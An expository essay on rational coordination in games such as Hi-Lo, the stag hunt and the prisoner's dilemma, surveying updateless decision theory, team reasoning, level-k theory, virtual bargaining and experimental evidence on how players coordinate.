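Dai had earlier suggested that a copy should consider herself to be both players. He gave this up because it fails when the players want different things. In his "amnesiac" prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners have forgotten which of them is A and which is B. They each get one year if both cooperate and five years if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets three months and the other gets ten years. A prisoner who considered himself to be both would cooperate, which Dai finds counterintuitive because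 a prisoner who expects the other to cooperate will serve less time by defecting. Someone who accepts evidential decision theory might well cooperate, so the case won't persuade everybody. This conflict doesn't arise in the game with the TVs, where the copies want the same thing.

Meulemans and colleagues consider artificial agents that really might be near-copies, because they are instances of the same base model. The agents in their theory predict their own actions as well as the rest of the world, so an agent that learns about itself also learns something about similar agents. In the most general version, agents start by giving more probability to worlds with short descriptions. Two similar agents have a shorter description than two different ones, so each agent expects some similarity from the start.

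Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents whose initial beliefs contain a grain of truth, as in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, come close to an equilibrium in which each does what is best given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are linked to others'. But such an equilibrium need not be the best one. An agent that always chooses Lo never finds out what the other would have done if it had chosen Hi, so it could go on believing that the other would have chosen Lo anyway. Believing that choices are linked also does not make them so. Two strangers may each be convinced that the other thinks exactly as they do, and one or both may be wrong.

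### Choosing a policy in advance

Dai later proposed updateless decision theory, in which an agent doesn't need to ask what one copy's choice reveals about the other's. She chooses the complete policy, covering everything she might observe, that looks best according to the beliefs she had before observing anything. She then does what that policy prescribes for what she has observed.

The way the agent searches for a policy can affect which equilibrium she reaches. Suppose two copies of her play Hi-Lo, and one gets a card marked "row" and the other a card marked "column". In the first version of the theory, she considers each card separately. If she expects to choose Lo on seeing "column", then Lo is also her best response to "row", so the copies can get stuck at the worse equilibrium. In the next version, she compares whole policies and picks "Hi on either card". *Conceptual Problems with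 UDT and Policy Selection* describes this change as ensuring that an agent can hunt stag with itself.

Something similar holds for separate agents, provided they all have the same utility function. As with Bacharach's benefactors, the combination of policies that is best by that function is always an equilibrium. If one agent could do better by departing from it alone, the result would also be better by the shared function, so the original combination wouldn't have been the best. The choice of Hi in Hi-Lo is an example.

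The argument shows only that a player can't gain by departing from the jointly best policy if the others follow it too, so she still needs an assumption about the others to justify following it. (Lo, Lo) is an equilibrium in the same sense. When several combinations tie for best, as in the coin game, the argument doesn't even identify a policy to follow.

### Why the approach is hard to extend

A single agent can coordinate with herself in this way because all her copies start from the same beliefs, but different agents may not share starting beliefs. If Ann initially believes that Bob will very likely choose Lo, her best policy is to choose Lo, but Bob may have started with the opposite expectation. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* compares this to moral theories in which people agree on principles from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they will turn out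 to be. People who have set aside everything they know cannot check that they are all reasoning from the same starting beliefs.

The problem is worse when players have different aims. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. An updateless driver can do well with a policy of never swerving if the other driver reacts to what she does. But two updateless drivers will both want to commit themselves first. Each gains by deciding earlier, and therefore with less information, which the essay calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Ordinary players can learn from experience which equilibrium they are in, but a player who refuses to update on what she learns gives up this advantage. Learning through repeated play isn't a complete solution, since repetition creates many new equilibria, some of them very bad. One commenter adds that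 when players aim at different equilibria, no strategy is best against everybody.

Kosoy (2015), in *Superrationality in arbitrary games*, considers players who each choose a program that reads the other player's program and then picks an option in the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, one such program cooperates with any program that begins with the same text and defects against all others. If both players choose it, they both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching. But the players still face a selection problem, now among programs instead of options, because it is also an equilibrium for both to choose a program that always defects or, in Hi-Lo, one that always picks Lo.

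Kosoy tries to remove the bad equilibria by restricting the programs and requiring that the equilibrium survive certain kinds of small mistakes. Kosoy believes mutual cooperation is then the only solution of the prisoner's dilemma at the first level of the theory, but leaves open whether the method avoids inefficient outcomes in general. Kosoy says it isn't even clear what a correct decision theory should achieve in asymmetric games.

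### Choosing as though the other will foresee it

A player can also reason as if the choices were linked without believing that they are. In strong Stackelberg reasoning, which Andrew Colman and Michael Bacharach proposed, each player chooses as though the other will foresee her choice and make a best reply to it. Ann supposes that Bob would answer Hi with Hi and Lo with Lo, so she chooses Hi. Gold and Colman stress that she doesn't have to believe Bob can foresee her choice. She supposes it to clarify the problem.

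In Hi-Lo this compares 2 with 1, as full linkage does, but the two methods differ in other games. A Stackelberg reasoner expects the other player to make the best reply to her choice rather than match it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to cooperation is defection, so she defects. In Aumann's stag hunt, she compares 9 with 7 and hunts stag. In the battle of the sexes, where one player prefers the ballet and the other the fight, each chooses their own favorite, expecting the other to give way, and they end up at different events. The method works only when the choices it recommends to the players form an equilibrium.

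Gold and Colman trace the device to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who used it to find out how much a player of a zero-sum game can guarantee herself. It is obviously justified there, because an opponent who foresees your choice will use it against you, and supposing that he does prepares you for the worst. In Hi-Lo the same supposition is optimistic, because Ann benefits if Bob foresees her choice. If he doesn't, Hi may give her nothing.

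Her supposition is correct if Bob reasons the same way, since each then makes a best reply to the other. But many suppositions would prove correct if both players shared them. If both chose as though the other were bound to choose Lo, they would both choose Lo and be right. *Rationalizability, Observability and Common Knowledge* gives Ann a better reason to choose Hi, because its players really are unsure whether the other will see their move.

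### Virtual bargaining

The psychologists Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater suggest that people use virtual bargaining, in which each player works out what the players would agree on if they could negotiate, and then does her part. If both players can foresee the agreement, they seem not to need the negotiation. In Hi-Lo the agreement would obviously be (Hi, Hi), and Gold and Colman think the same is arguably true of the stag hunt.

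Gold and Colman ask why the fact that people *would* have agreed on something should give them a reason to do it. They grant that real contracts and bargains can give reasons, but here nobody has bargained. They quote the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's remark that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Dworkin meant that there are no grounds for enforcing such a contract, and Gold and Colman add that there are equally no rational grounds for expecting the other player to keep to it.

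Aumann's argument about promises strengthens their objection. If the other player learns nothing even from an actual promise to hunt stag, she can hardly learn more from an imagined one. In Hi-Lo an actual promise is credible, but it is useful because Ann learns something about Bob when she hears him make it. If she only imagines him making it, she learns nothing she didn't already know from the payoffs.

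In the coin game, imagining a negotiation does not help. If Ann and Bob could talk, one of them would say "heads" or "tails" and the other would agree. The word chosen would depend on who spoke first and what came to mind, and neither can find this out by imagining the conversation.

A defender could reply that people do reason by virtual bargaining, so Ann can expect Bob to reach the same agreement as she does. That would give her a good reason to choose Hi. But this is the same kind of reason Schelling offered for choosing what stands out, and it rests on evidence about how people think. If people generally imagined bad bargains and kept to them, Ann would have just as good a reason to do the same.

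### Reasoning without beliefs about the other player

In *Rational Coordination Without Beliefs*, Colombo and Guala (2021) try to justify choosing Hi without a link or an agreement. In their example, Ann and Bob are married, and on the way home from work one has to pick up the children while the other shops for dinner. Ann works near the shop and Bob near the nursery. Ann has left her phone at the office, so they can't discuss it. Both ways of dividing the work are equilibria, but it is clearly better for Ann to shop and Bob to fetch the children.

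Colombo and Guala think Ann should stop trying to work out what Bob expects. In their "belief-less reasoning", she starts from the fact that each of them wants the best result for themselves, sees that one combination of actions is the best way for both to get it, and concludes that she will do her part and Bob will do his. Any prediction she makes about Bob comes at the end of the argument, whereas best-reply reasoning starts with one.

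Team reasoning has the same structure, except that it starts from a goal of the team. What the philosopher Adam Morton calls solution thinking also has this structure. A person first thinks of an outcome everybody involved would want, then works out the actions that lead to it and performs her own. Colombo and Guala see no need for a team in Hi-Lo, because the players' individual goals already point to the same combination.

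To justify the method, they appeal to a Principle of Relevant Information, which requires a decision-maker to use all the information relevant to her problem and ignore everything else. Thinking about each other's beliefs does not settle the choice in Hi-Lo, so, they argue, the players should treat those beliefs as irrelevant. That leaves the payoffs, which single out (Hi, Hi). If it is common knowledge that both players are rational in this sense, each can assume that the other is ignoring beliefs too.

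This avoids Gold and Colman's question in its original form, since nobody has to imagine an agreement. But a similar question applies to Ann's step from the best combination to her own choice. Colombo and Guala acknowledge that standard game theorists will see a gap here, because Ann can carry out only her part of the combination. They reply that these critics assume a rational choice must depend on beliefs about the other player, which is the point in dispute.

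That seems fair as a reply to anyone who merely cites the standard theory, but the principle still doesn't do what they need. Information can be relevant even when one can't get it. A driver who can't find out whether a bridge is open would be wrong to conclude that it doesn't matter. Bob's choice matters to Ann in the same way, since it determines whether Hi gives her 2 or nothing. The principle may give her a reason to stop searching for his beliefs, but it doesn't follow that she can decide as if they made no difference.

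Colombo and Guala also say that the payoffs show which means are *objectively* best. This is true of the best means for Ann and Bob together, but the objectively best means for Ann alone depends on what Bob will do. If he will choose Lo, her best choice is also Lo. To conclude from the payoffs that she should choose Hi, Ann has to ask what would be best for both of them to do, and treat the answer as settling what she should do herself. Sugden made the same complaint about Gauthier's principle of coordination.

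The method's limits fit this diagnosis. Colombo and Guala apply it only where one equilibrium is better for everybody than every other outcome. In Chicken, no outcome is best for both drivers, so the reasoning can't begin. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can see that defection is best without considering the other's beliefs, so the principle has nothing to remove, and belief-less reasoners defect. Aumann's stag hunt meets the condition, but the advice is harder to accept there than in Hi-Lo, because Ann would have to hunt stag without asking how likely Bob is to join her, even though hare is much safer.

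## What experiments show about how players coordinate

Almost everyone who plays Hi-Lo chooses Hi, but this does little to distinguish between the rival accounts, because nearly all of them predict it. Payoff dominance, team reasoning, an imagined bargain and even the assumption that the other player is equally likely to choose Hi or Lo all lead to (Hi, Hi). Behaviour is more informative in games where the accounts make different predictions, either because the better equilibrium is risky or because the players' best plan isn't to aim for the largest payoff.

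### Groups that slide to the worst equilibrium

In 1990 John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published an experiment with a kind of stag hunt for 14 to 16 people. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes it in detail. Each student chose a whole number from 1 to 7, which stood for effort, and earned in dollars

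0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number).

Each player gets $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1, but a player who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 gets only $0.10. When everyone chooses the same number, no player can raise the group's lowest number alone, and a player who chooses a lower number loses 20 cents to save 10 for each number they go down. So there are seven equilibria, one for each number everyone could choose, and all players rank them in the same order.

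The students couldn't talk, and after each round they usually learned only the lowest number. Their first choices varied widely, but by the tenth round 72 per cent of them were choosing 1, the worst of the seven equilibria. The experimenters then made effort free, so that choosing 7 could never hurt. In the first round after the change 84 per cent chose 7, and by the fifth 96 per cent did. When effort became costly again, 84 per cent were choosing 1 within five rounds. The rounds in which nearly everyone chose 7 had not set a useful precedent, perhaps because the students could see that the reason for choosing 7 was gone.

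The size of the group matters a great deal. Suppose a player in a group of 15 thinks that each of the others will choose 7 with probability *p* and otherwise 1. Choosing 7 instead of 1 gains her 60 cents if all 14 choose 7 and loses her 60 cents if any of them doesn't, so it is worthwhile only if *p*¹⁴ is above one-half, which requires *p* to be above 0.95. With one other player, *p* would only have to be above 0.5. Crawford observes that most people seem to consider the highest number a good bet in small groups but not in large ones, although the argument that it is best for everyone doesn't depend on the size of the group.

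*The effect of intergroup competition on group coordination* (Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel, 2002) reports that other experimenters have found the same decline many times. In the paper's own experiment, students played ten rounds in groups of seven, with the same payoffs in pesetas instead of cents. About half chose 7 in the first round, and the average choice was above 5.5. By the last round the average had fallen to about 2.5. The students who started at 7 were much too hopeful, because even if each of the other six had an even chance of choosing 7, all six would do so only one time in 64.

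This is bad news for payoff dominance as a prediction, but less so for team reasoning in Bacharach's version. Suppose each of 15 players identifies with the group with probability ω, and the others choose 1. If the identifiers choose 7, everyone gains 60 cents when all 15 identify, and each identifier loses 60 cents when somebody doesn't. On average the plan pays only if

ω¹⁵ > ω − ω¹⁵, which means ω¹⁴ > 1/2.

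So identifiers need as much confidence in the other players as selfish players do, and a group-minded player who has just seen a low minimum has good reason to give up on the best combination. The slide does count against the view that people work out that combination and do their part in it whatever they have learned about the others.

### Competition with another group

Bornstein and colleagues stopped most of the decline by making two groups of seven compete. Members of the group with the higher minimum got the usual payoffs, and members of the other group got nothing. In a tie, everyone got half the usual payoffs. The average choice in the last round was 5.3, but the average minimum was only 4.1. Telling each group the other's minimum, without competition, had no effect.

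Competing against a rival group may have made people think as a group, but it also changed what they stood to lose. Choosing 1 no longer guaranteed 70 pesetas, since a tie at 1 paid 35 and a loss paid nothing. A player whose group is going to lose anyway can also choose a higher number without earning less. This probably matters, because groups raised their minimum after about half of their losses but only about a quarter of their wins and ties.

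In a milder version, everybody got the usual payoffs and each winner got a bonus of 100 pesetas, so choosing 1 was as safe as before. The final average was 4, still well above the 2.4 for comparable groups that did not compete, but with only five pairs of competing groups, the difference narrowly missed conventional statistical significance. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a change in how people see the game, but how much is unclear from this experiment.

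Bornstein and colleagues cite work by Russell Cooper and others in which even pairs often settled on the worse of two equilibria. They also describe a three-player game studied by Claudia Keser and others. Players who sat in a circle and interacted with their neighbours converged on the risk-dominant equilibrium, while players who kept the same partners learned to reach the payoff-dominant one. The difference fits the models of rare mistakes and repeated play fairly well, since a fixed partner can learn from what you do and reward you for it.

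### What talking does

Aumann argued that promises would convey nothing in his stag hunt, because a player who means to hunt hare also gains if the other hunts stag. Charness tested this by letting one player send the other a message about his choice. When the sender wrote the message before choosing, a promise to cooperate was usually sincere, the receiver usually believed it, and the pair usually reached the better equilibrium. Messages helped much less when the sender had to choose first.

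Aumann's argument gives no reason for this difference, because a sender who hunts hare wants the receiver to hunt stag whether he sends his message before or after choosing. A dislike of lying doesn't obviously explain it either, since a false message is a lie in both cases, though people may mind breaking their word more than misreporting what they have already done. A more natural explanation is that a message sent beforehand works as a proposal. The sender hasn't decided yet and is suggesting what both players should do. If he proposes stag and expects the receiver to agree, stag is also his own best choice.

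The argument still holds, because real receivers know something that Aumann's players don't about how people treat their own proposals. Team reasoners would find such a message useful as assurance that the sender will do their part. But a receiver who only wants the best reply would find it just as useful once she knows that senders usually keep their word, so the success of talk doesn't show which kind of reasoning players use.

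### Reasoning a few steps ahead

The main individualistic rival to team reasoning in this literature is level-k theory, which sorts players by how many steps ahead they reason. A level-0 player doesn't think about the other player and, in the standard version, picks each option with equal probability. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. Cognitive hierarchy theory is the same except that each player makes the best reply to a mixture of all the levels below her own.

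In Hi-Lo, a level-1 player believes her partner is equally likely to choose Hi or Lo. She expects 1 from Hi and ½ from Lo, so she chooses Hi, as do players at higher levels. The principle of indifference leads to the same calculation. In level-k theory, some people believe the odds are even, others expect them to believe it, and nobody reasons very far, but the belief need not be justified.

Level-k theory also has trouble with the minimum-effort game. In a group of seven, a level-1 player thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance, (6/7)⁶, that all six others will choose 2 or more. She should therefore choose 1 from the first round, and so should higher-level players. The groups ended up close to 1, but about half of Bornstein and colleagues' students chose 7 in the first round. Payoff dominance therefore fits the early choices better than the later ones, whereas level-k theory fits the later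 ones better.

The theory can't explain why people match on heads in the coin game if level-0 players choose at random. Some versions therefore assume that level-0 players favour whatever stands out, and that the others anticipate this. Lewis's account of salience has much the same structure. Researchers can test this idea by asking people to pick something with no partner to match, and comparing the answers with what people choose when they do have a partner. Bardsley and colleagues made this comparison and also asked people to guess what others would pick. Bardsley and Ule report that in some games, the most common choice of people trying to match differed from both the most common pick and the most common guess. When the options were Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar, people trying to match most often chose Ford, the only ordinary make in the list.

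This looks like a search for an option that would work for both players. But the salience version did well in many other games, and even the Ford result has another explanation. Ford is the best reply to a level-0 player who chooses at random between "the ordinary car" and "a luxury car" rather than among the four names.

### Two tens and a nine

A cleaner test needs a game in which the team's best option is a poor reply to a partner who chooses at random. In a smaller version of Schelling's game with three 10s and a 9, two players each choose one of three options. Matching on either of the first two pays each player 10, matching on the third pays each player 9, and a mismatch pays nothing. The players have no shared way to tell the two 10s apart.

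A level-1 player thinks the other is equally likely to choose any of the three options. Her expected payoff is then 10/3 from choosing a 10 and 3 from choosing the 9, so she picks one of the 10s. A level-2 player expects the other to pick one of the 10s, so she does too. Team reasoners instead compare plans for both players. If both go for a 10, they choose the same one half the time and get 5 on average, but if both go for the 9, they get 9 for certain, so team reasoners should choose the 9.

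Two qualifications limit what this game can show. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) point out in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* that the 9 is also the payoff-dominant choice when the 10s are indistinguishable, because the players can't jointly aim at either 10. So someone who picks the 9 may be reasoning as an individual and using payoff dominance to select an equilibrium. The level-1 prediction also depends on what level-0 players randomise over. If they are equally likely to choose "the 9" or "a 10", the 9 is worth 4.5 to a level-1 player and each 10 only 2.5, so she also picks the 9.

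Bardsley and colleagues ran two experiments that included games of this type, such as one with four 10s and a 9. In Amsterdam, large majorities chose the 9. In Nottingham, participants chose all the options about equally often, which neither team reasoning nor cognitive hierarchy theory predicts. They conclude that the Amsterdam experiment strongly supports team reasoning and the Nottingham experiment supports cognitive hierarchy theory, but the support in Nottingham must have come from other games.

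The two experiments had similar designs, but participants also played matching games with names or pictures, and these games differed between the experiments. In Amsterdam, the successful choice in the matching games was often the odd one out. Bardsley and colleagues speculate that participants carried over the habit of looking for the odd one out, which made them ready to see the 9 that way among the 10s. If so, the Amsterdam participants may have needed a hint to recognise the best plan for the pair, and the majorities would be weaker evidence for team reasoning than they first appear.

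Faillo and colleagues studied when people use each kind of reasoning. Their participants played eighteen games, including the one with two 10s and a 9, on a screen showing three circles of the same colour, one on the left, one on the right and one at the bottom. A pair could in principle have coordinated on, say, the left-hand 10. But for that to beat the 9, each player would have to see the same 10 as the more obvious one with a probability of about 0.95, which seems unlikely for circles that differ only in position.

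Neither theory did well across all eighteen games. People were more likely to choose the team's best option when it divided the money more equally than the others, and less likely when each of the other outcomes, taken alone, was better for both players, as the 10s are. It takes an extra step of reasoning to see that an outcome which looks worse is the best one the pair can count on. Faillo and colleagues mention a study by van Elten and Penczynski that supports this explanation. Players in that study sent each other written recommendations, and very few of the messages mentioned the difficulty of matching on one of two similar options.

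Equality can have a very large effect on which outcome players choose. Faillo and colleagues report an experiment by Bett and others in which two outcomes paid 7 to one player and 6 to the other, each favouring a different player, and a third paid 6 to both. Everyone chose the third, and 78 per cent still chose it when it paid only 5 to both. But in an experiment by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, the third outcome paid 7 to one player and 5 to the other, and only 7 per cent chose it, even though it had its own colour to make it stand out. The total was 12, as when both got 6, and the pair would still have done much better by aiming for it than by guessing between the other two. The experiments differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but a theory that people maximise the pair's expected payoff can't explain a gap of this size. Conflicts of interest also weaken focal points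 in bargaining games without talk.

### Games that punish a mismatch

Bardsley and Ule wanted a game in which a failed level-k prediction couldn't be explained away by redescribing the options. Two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If they match, each wins that many units of money, and if they don't, each loses the larger of the two numbers. The pair does best if both choose 10. Against a partner who chooses at random, though, choosing 10 loses 8 units on average, while choosing 2 or 3 loses 5.2, the smallest average loss possible.

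Of the 44 participants, 64 per cent chose 10 and only 7 per cent chose 2 or 3. When the same people played with a partner whose number a computer drew at random, only 14 per cent chose 10. So most of them did not treat another person as a random device. They also responded poorly to the random numbers, most often choosing 1, which on average is never better than 2.

A second experiment, with 90 new participants, tested whether people had chosen 10 only because it is a round number at the end of the scale. It kept the numbers from 1 to 10 but moved the best outcome to 7, 8 or 5. In one version, matching on a prime number paid its face value and matching on any other number paid half. In another, the players had to work out that the best number was 8!/7!. Between 46 and 50 per cent chose the best number for the pair, far more than chose the best reply to random play.

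Some participants also seem to have played cautiously in these harder games. They played again with a computer that they knew would choose the best number for the pair. Of the 35 who changed their choice, 26 had picked a lower number with the human partner than with the computer. Some of them had apparently found the best number but weren't sure that another person would. The experiments are good evidence against the theory that people respond to imagined random play. They are weaker evidence for team reasoning in particular, because following a payoff-dominance principle, or choosing as though the other player will foresee one's choice, also leads to the best match.

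### Passing up the best reply

If the best outcome for the pair isn't an equilibrium at all, no principle for choosing among equilibria can recommend it. Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008), in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, gave 81 participants five games of this kind, with payoffs in pounds. The first was:

| | E | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **E** | 6, 6 | 9, 5 | 5, 5 |
| **D** | 5, 9 | 7, 7 | 9, 5 |
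| **C** | 5, 5 | 5, 9 | 8, 8 |

The only equilibrium is (E, E), since the best reply to C is D, the best reply to D is E, and the best reply to E is E. But (C, C) is better for both players. In this game, 53 per cent chose C, 32 per cent D and 15 per cent E. Across the five games, between 53 and 86 per cent chose the option that was best for the pair. In every game, at least three-quarters of them expected the other player to choose it too. In the game above, those players expected to get £8 when they could have expected £9 by switching to D.

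The 86 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because in that game C is also the best reply to a partner who chooses at random. In the three games where another option is the best reply to random play, between 53 and 57 per cent chose C. Faillo and colleagues add that many participants behaved like level-0 or level-1 players, which may mean that they found tables with nine cells too difficult.

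Kindness could also matter here, although it can't explain the choice of Hi in Hi-Lo. In each of the five games, (C, C) has the largest total payoff, so a player who cares equally about both payoffs and expects the other to choose C should choose C too. Most participants who chose C did expect the other player to do the same. Their choices are hard to reconcile with selfish best-reply reasoning, but they don't show that the agent was the pair rather than a considerate individual.

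In another experiment, the same participants faced games with short stories attached. When the story was about collecting money for charity or for a campaign against a test site for genetically modified crops, 59 and 49 per cent chose the option that was best for the pair. Only 23 and 22 per cent did so when it was about a prize draw or a game of poker, although the real payments went to the players in every case. Differences in the payoffs do not explain this. Compared with the selfish option, the collective one added only £1 to the pair's total in the charity and campaign stories, but £3 in the prize draw and £2 in the poker game. This is consistent with the idea that a description can prompt people to see a problem as one for "us", though it might also prompt them to be generous.

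### Do people who feel like a group reason like one?

Researchers can rarely identify team reasoning from choices alone, so another approach is to look for its supposed cause, identification with a group. If such identification leads people to reason as a team, then stronger identification should make them choose the team's option more often. Level-k theory predicts no such connection.

Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022), in *Testing team reasoning*, looked for one with games like the 10, 10, 9 game. Participants saw a row of cards, such as five marked 10 and one marked 9, and had to pick the same card as their partner. Each card had a pattern on the back that only the computer could see, and the computer shuffled the row separately for each player, so they could not use position to coordinate. Afterwards, participants showed how close they felt to their partner by choosing from pairs of circles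 that overlapped to different degrees.

The first experiment, with 632 people online, was designed to make half of the participants feel like a group. They counted words like "we" and "our" in a text, had a partner of the same nationality and political preference, and shared one lottery with that partner, while the others counted words like "they" and had separate lotteries. This had no detectable effect on how close they felt. Participants in the group condition chose the team's option in 4.8 of the 10 games on average, compared with 4.9 for the others. Across all participants, though, those who felt closer chose it somewhat more often, with a correlation of 0.18, which accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in their choices.

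In the second experiment, 220 people came to the laboratory with a friend and played either with the friend or with a stranger. Friends felt much closer to each other than strangers did, but they chose the team's option hardly more often, 10.0 times in 20 games against 9.6. They matched slightly less often than strangers, on 4.6 cards against 5.2. The correlation between closeness and team choices was 0.25 among strangers and almost zero among friends. When Thom and colleagues grouped the participants by their pattern of choices, 46 per cent of the strangers seemed to be following a team strategy, compared with 21 per cent of the friends.

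Thom and colleagues suggest that friends predicted each other's choices from what they knew about each other, and that this replaced team reasoning. Some evidence supports this, since friends' choices depended on what they thought their partner was aiming for, while strangers' choices didn't. If they are right, identification matters mostly when people have little other basis for choosing. But they proposed this explanation after the results, and their original prediction that friends would reason as a team more than strangers do failed. The correlations are also hard to interpret because participants rated their closeness after playing. Spending twenty games looking for the card that would work for both players may make someone feel closer to her partner.

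Players who think about what would work for both of them can also get the answer wrong. With five cards marked 10 and one marked 1, the card marked 1 is the easiest to find, but it pays only 1, whereas two players who each pick a 10 at random get 2 on average. A player who always looks for the odd one out will choose the 1. She is reasoning as a member of a team but making a mistake, so a test that assumes perfect calculation would count her choice as evidence against team reasoning.

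### What the choices don't settle

Even if experimenters could observe people's reasoning directly, that would not be enough to tell whether it was rational. In the game with four 10s and a 9, a player who only wants the best reply should choose the 9 if more than about 22 per cent of the others do. Far more than that chose it in Amsterdam, so the 9 was the better choice there. In Nottingham, participants chose the five options about equally often, so a 10 was worth about 2 to such a player and the 9 about 1.8. A team reasoner who chose the 9 in both cities would have reasoned the same way each time, but the 9 was the best reply only in Amsterdam.

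A defender of team reasoning can reply that this is the wrong standard. In both places, the pair's best plan was to choose the 9, and the Nottingham players missed it. The frequencies can't settle the dispute, because both sides accept them and disagree about whether a player should hold the other's choice fixed.

Such figures matter to accounts like Schelling's, Sugden's and Bacharach's, on which the right choice depends partly on what other people are like. Experiments can supply such facts, and the minimum-effort game shows how confident a player may need to be in the others. A student who chose 7 in the first round and earned only 10 cents had picked the best plan for the group, but somebody else had chosen a lower number. Whether she made a mistake depends on what she had reason to expect of the others, and on whether their failure to join in would have removed her reason to choose 7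 or only made it costly to act on.

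## Whether it is rational to reason as a member of a group

If the student who chose 7 identified with her group, team reasoning can explain her choice. But it doesn't explain why she should have identified with a room full of strangers, because it assumes that she already does. Browne (2018), in *Why Should We Team Reason?*, describes this as a gap between reasons for individuals and reasons for team members.

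The standard theory has a similar gap. It explains how Ann should pursue her aims as an individual, but not why she should decide as one.

### Identifying without a reason to

Gold divides the route to team reasoning into three steps. A person has to notice that she and others could act as a team, see this as relevant to her choice, and then act on it. Bacharach thought psychological processes, not choices, take her through these steps. He allowed that "me" and "us" might both come to mind at once, but thought people always evaluate their options from one frame or the other. If Ann asks which frame would serve her better, she is already thinking as an individual.

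People can still influence each other's frames. *Theories of Team Agency* quotes an example from Bacharach's notes, the question "Would you like to dance?", which gets the other person to think about what the two of them could do together. So Ann can have ordinary individual reasons to make Bob identify with the pair, and perhaps to make herself do so. But a reason to bring about a way of thinking isn't a reason for thinking that way, just as a bribe to believe something isn't evidence for it.

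Sugden treats the last two steps as choices that Ann can make once she has some assurance about the other people. But he doesn't think she can use instrumental rationality, which is about choosing the best means to given goals, to make these choices. Goals always belong to some agent, so she has to settle who the agent is before she can ask what would best achieve its goals.

On this view, individual reasoning is also just a way of thinking that people may or may not endorse, so anyone who demands an argument for team reasoning must also give one for best-reply reasoning. That is a fair reply to critics who treat the individual as the obvious default. But it means that if Ann endorses only best-reply reasoning and chooses Lo because she expects Bob to choose Lo, neither Sugden nor Bacharach can say she has reasoned badly. Yet most people who find Hi obvious would say that two players who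 both choose Lo have missed something, not just that they see the game differently.

### Hurley on choosing the unit

The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in a 1989 book that, to choose rationally, we should survey the possible units of agency, such as a person, a pair or a larger group, and ask which of them ought to act. In *The limits of individualism are not the limits of rationality* (Hurley, 2003), she adds that these units can overlap and that it is hard to justify always taking the individual as the unit.

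Hurley (2005), in *Rational Agency, Cooperation and Mind-reading*, separates the question of who acts from the question of whose goals count. On her account, we work out the consequences of what a unit does given what happens outside it. Bob's choice is outside the unit if the unit is Ann, but part of what the unit does if the unit is the pair. We can judge the pair's options by the pair's goals or by those of its members. So Ann can judge them by her own payoffs and still prefer that the pair be the unit, because the pair can bring about an outcome worth 2 to her, which she can't do alone. Hurley concludes that taking part in a collective unit can be rational in both Hi-Lo and the prisoner's dilemma.

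But Ann can't turn the pair into a unit by herself. She can only be ready to do her part, and what she gains depends on whether Bob is ready too. The footballer in Sugden's changing room could also see that it would be best if both players went right.

### Browne's objection

Browne argues that Hurley hasn't shown why an individual should become a team member. The advantages of coordination and cooperation don't require membership, and individuals will often do better without it. Browne also sees a more general problem, which we can spell out like this:

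1. An individual has an instrumental reason to become a team member only if she needs to be one to get some advantage.
2. It is rational for a team member to use team reasoning only under certain conditions, the most obvious being that she can count on the others to do their parts.
3. When those conditions hold, she can do at least as well by reasoning as an individual.
4. So she has no instrumental reason to become a team member.

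The first premise is too strong. If a bus and a train would both get Ann to work on time, she doesn't need the bus, but taking it isn't irrational. Similarly, showing that a player doesn't need to reason as a group member doesn't show that doing so would be a mistake, unless it also puts her at some disadvantage. Whether it does depends on the game.

In Hi-Lo, Ann loses by identifying with the pair only if she ignores what she knows about Bob. If she can count on him to choose Hi, she gets 2 by choosing Hi, whether she reasons as an individual or as a member of the pair. If she isn't sure he will, a careful team reasoner will take that into account, and because the two players' payoffs are always equal, whatever is then best for the pair is also best for Ann.

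The third premise is true of Ann in Hi-Lo, but she needs a reason to be confident in Bob. Suppose her reason is that she knows he identifies with the pair. Then she doesn't need to identify with it herself, and by the same argument he wouldn't need to if she did. But if both decline to identify with it for this reason, neither has grounds for confidence in the other, and the regress returns. The premise holds for each player if the other identifies with the pair, but it doesn't follow that neither needs to.

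Browne could answer that confidence can have other sources. A player who has read that nearly everybody chooses Hi, or has heard Bob promise to choose it, can expect Bob to choose Hi without being on a team with him. This seems right, and it means individuals can often get the benefits of coordination without identifying with anyone. But someone who relies on a record of past choices still can't say why people should have chosen Hi in the first place.

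Browne's argument is much stronger in the prisoner's dilemma, because Ann does better by defecting whether or not she can count on Bob to cooperate. Acting as a member of the group can therefore benefit her only if it changes what Bob does.

Ann's being a team reasoner might lead Bob to cooperate if he is good at reading people and cooperates only when he thinks she will. The calculation is then the same as when Ann expected Bob's choice to match hers, so she does better as a cooperator if he judges her correctly more than five times in seven. This gives her an individual reason to be someone who cooperates, but not specifically to be a team reasoner, since a visible habit of keeping her word would convince Bob just as well.

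So if we judge by Ann's own payoffs, Browne's objection defeats Hurley's claim about the prisoner's dilemma but is weaker against her claim about Hi-Lo.

### A person as a team over time

Gold and Colman question whether Ann's own payoffs should determine whether it is rational for her to reason as a member of the pair. If both Ann and the pair can be agents, we need a reason to judge the pair by Ann's goals rather than Ann by the pair's. An obvious reason is that Ann is the one who makes the choice.

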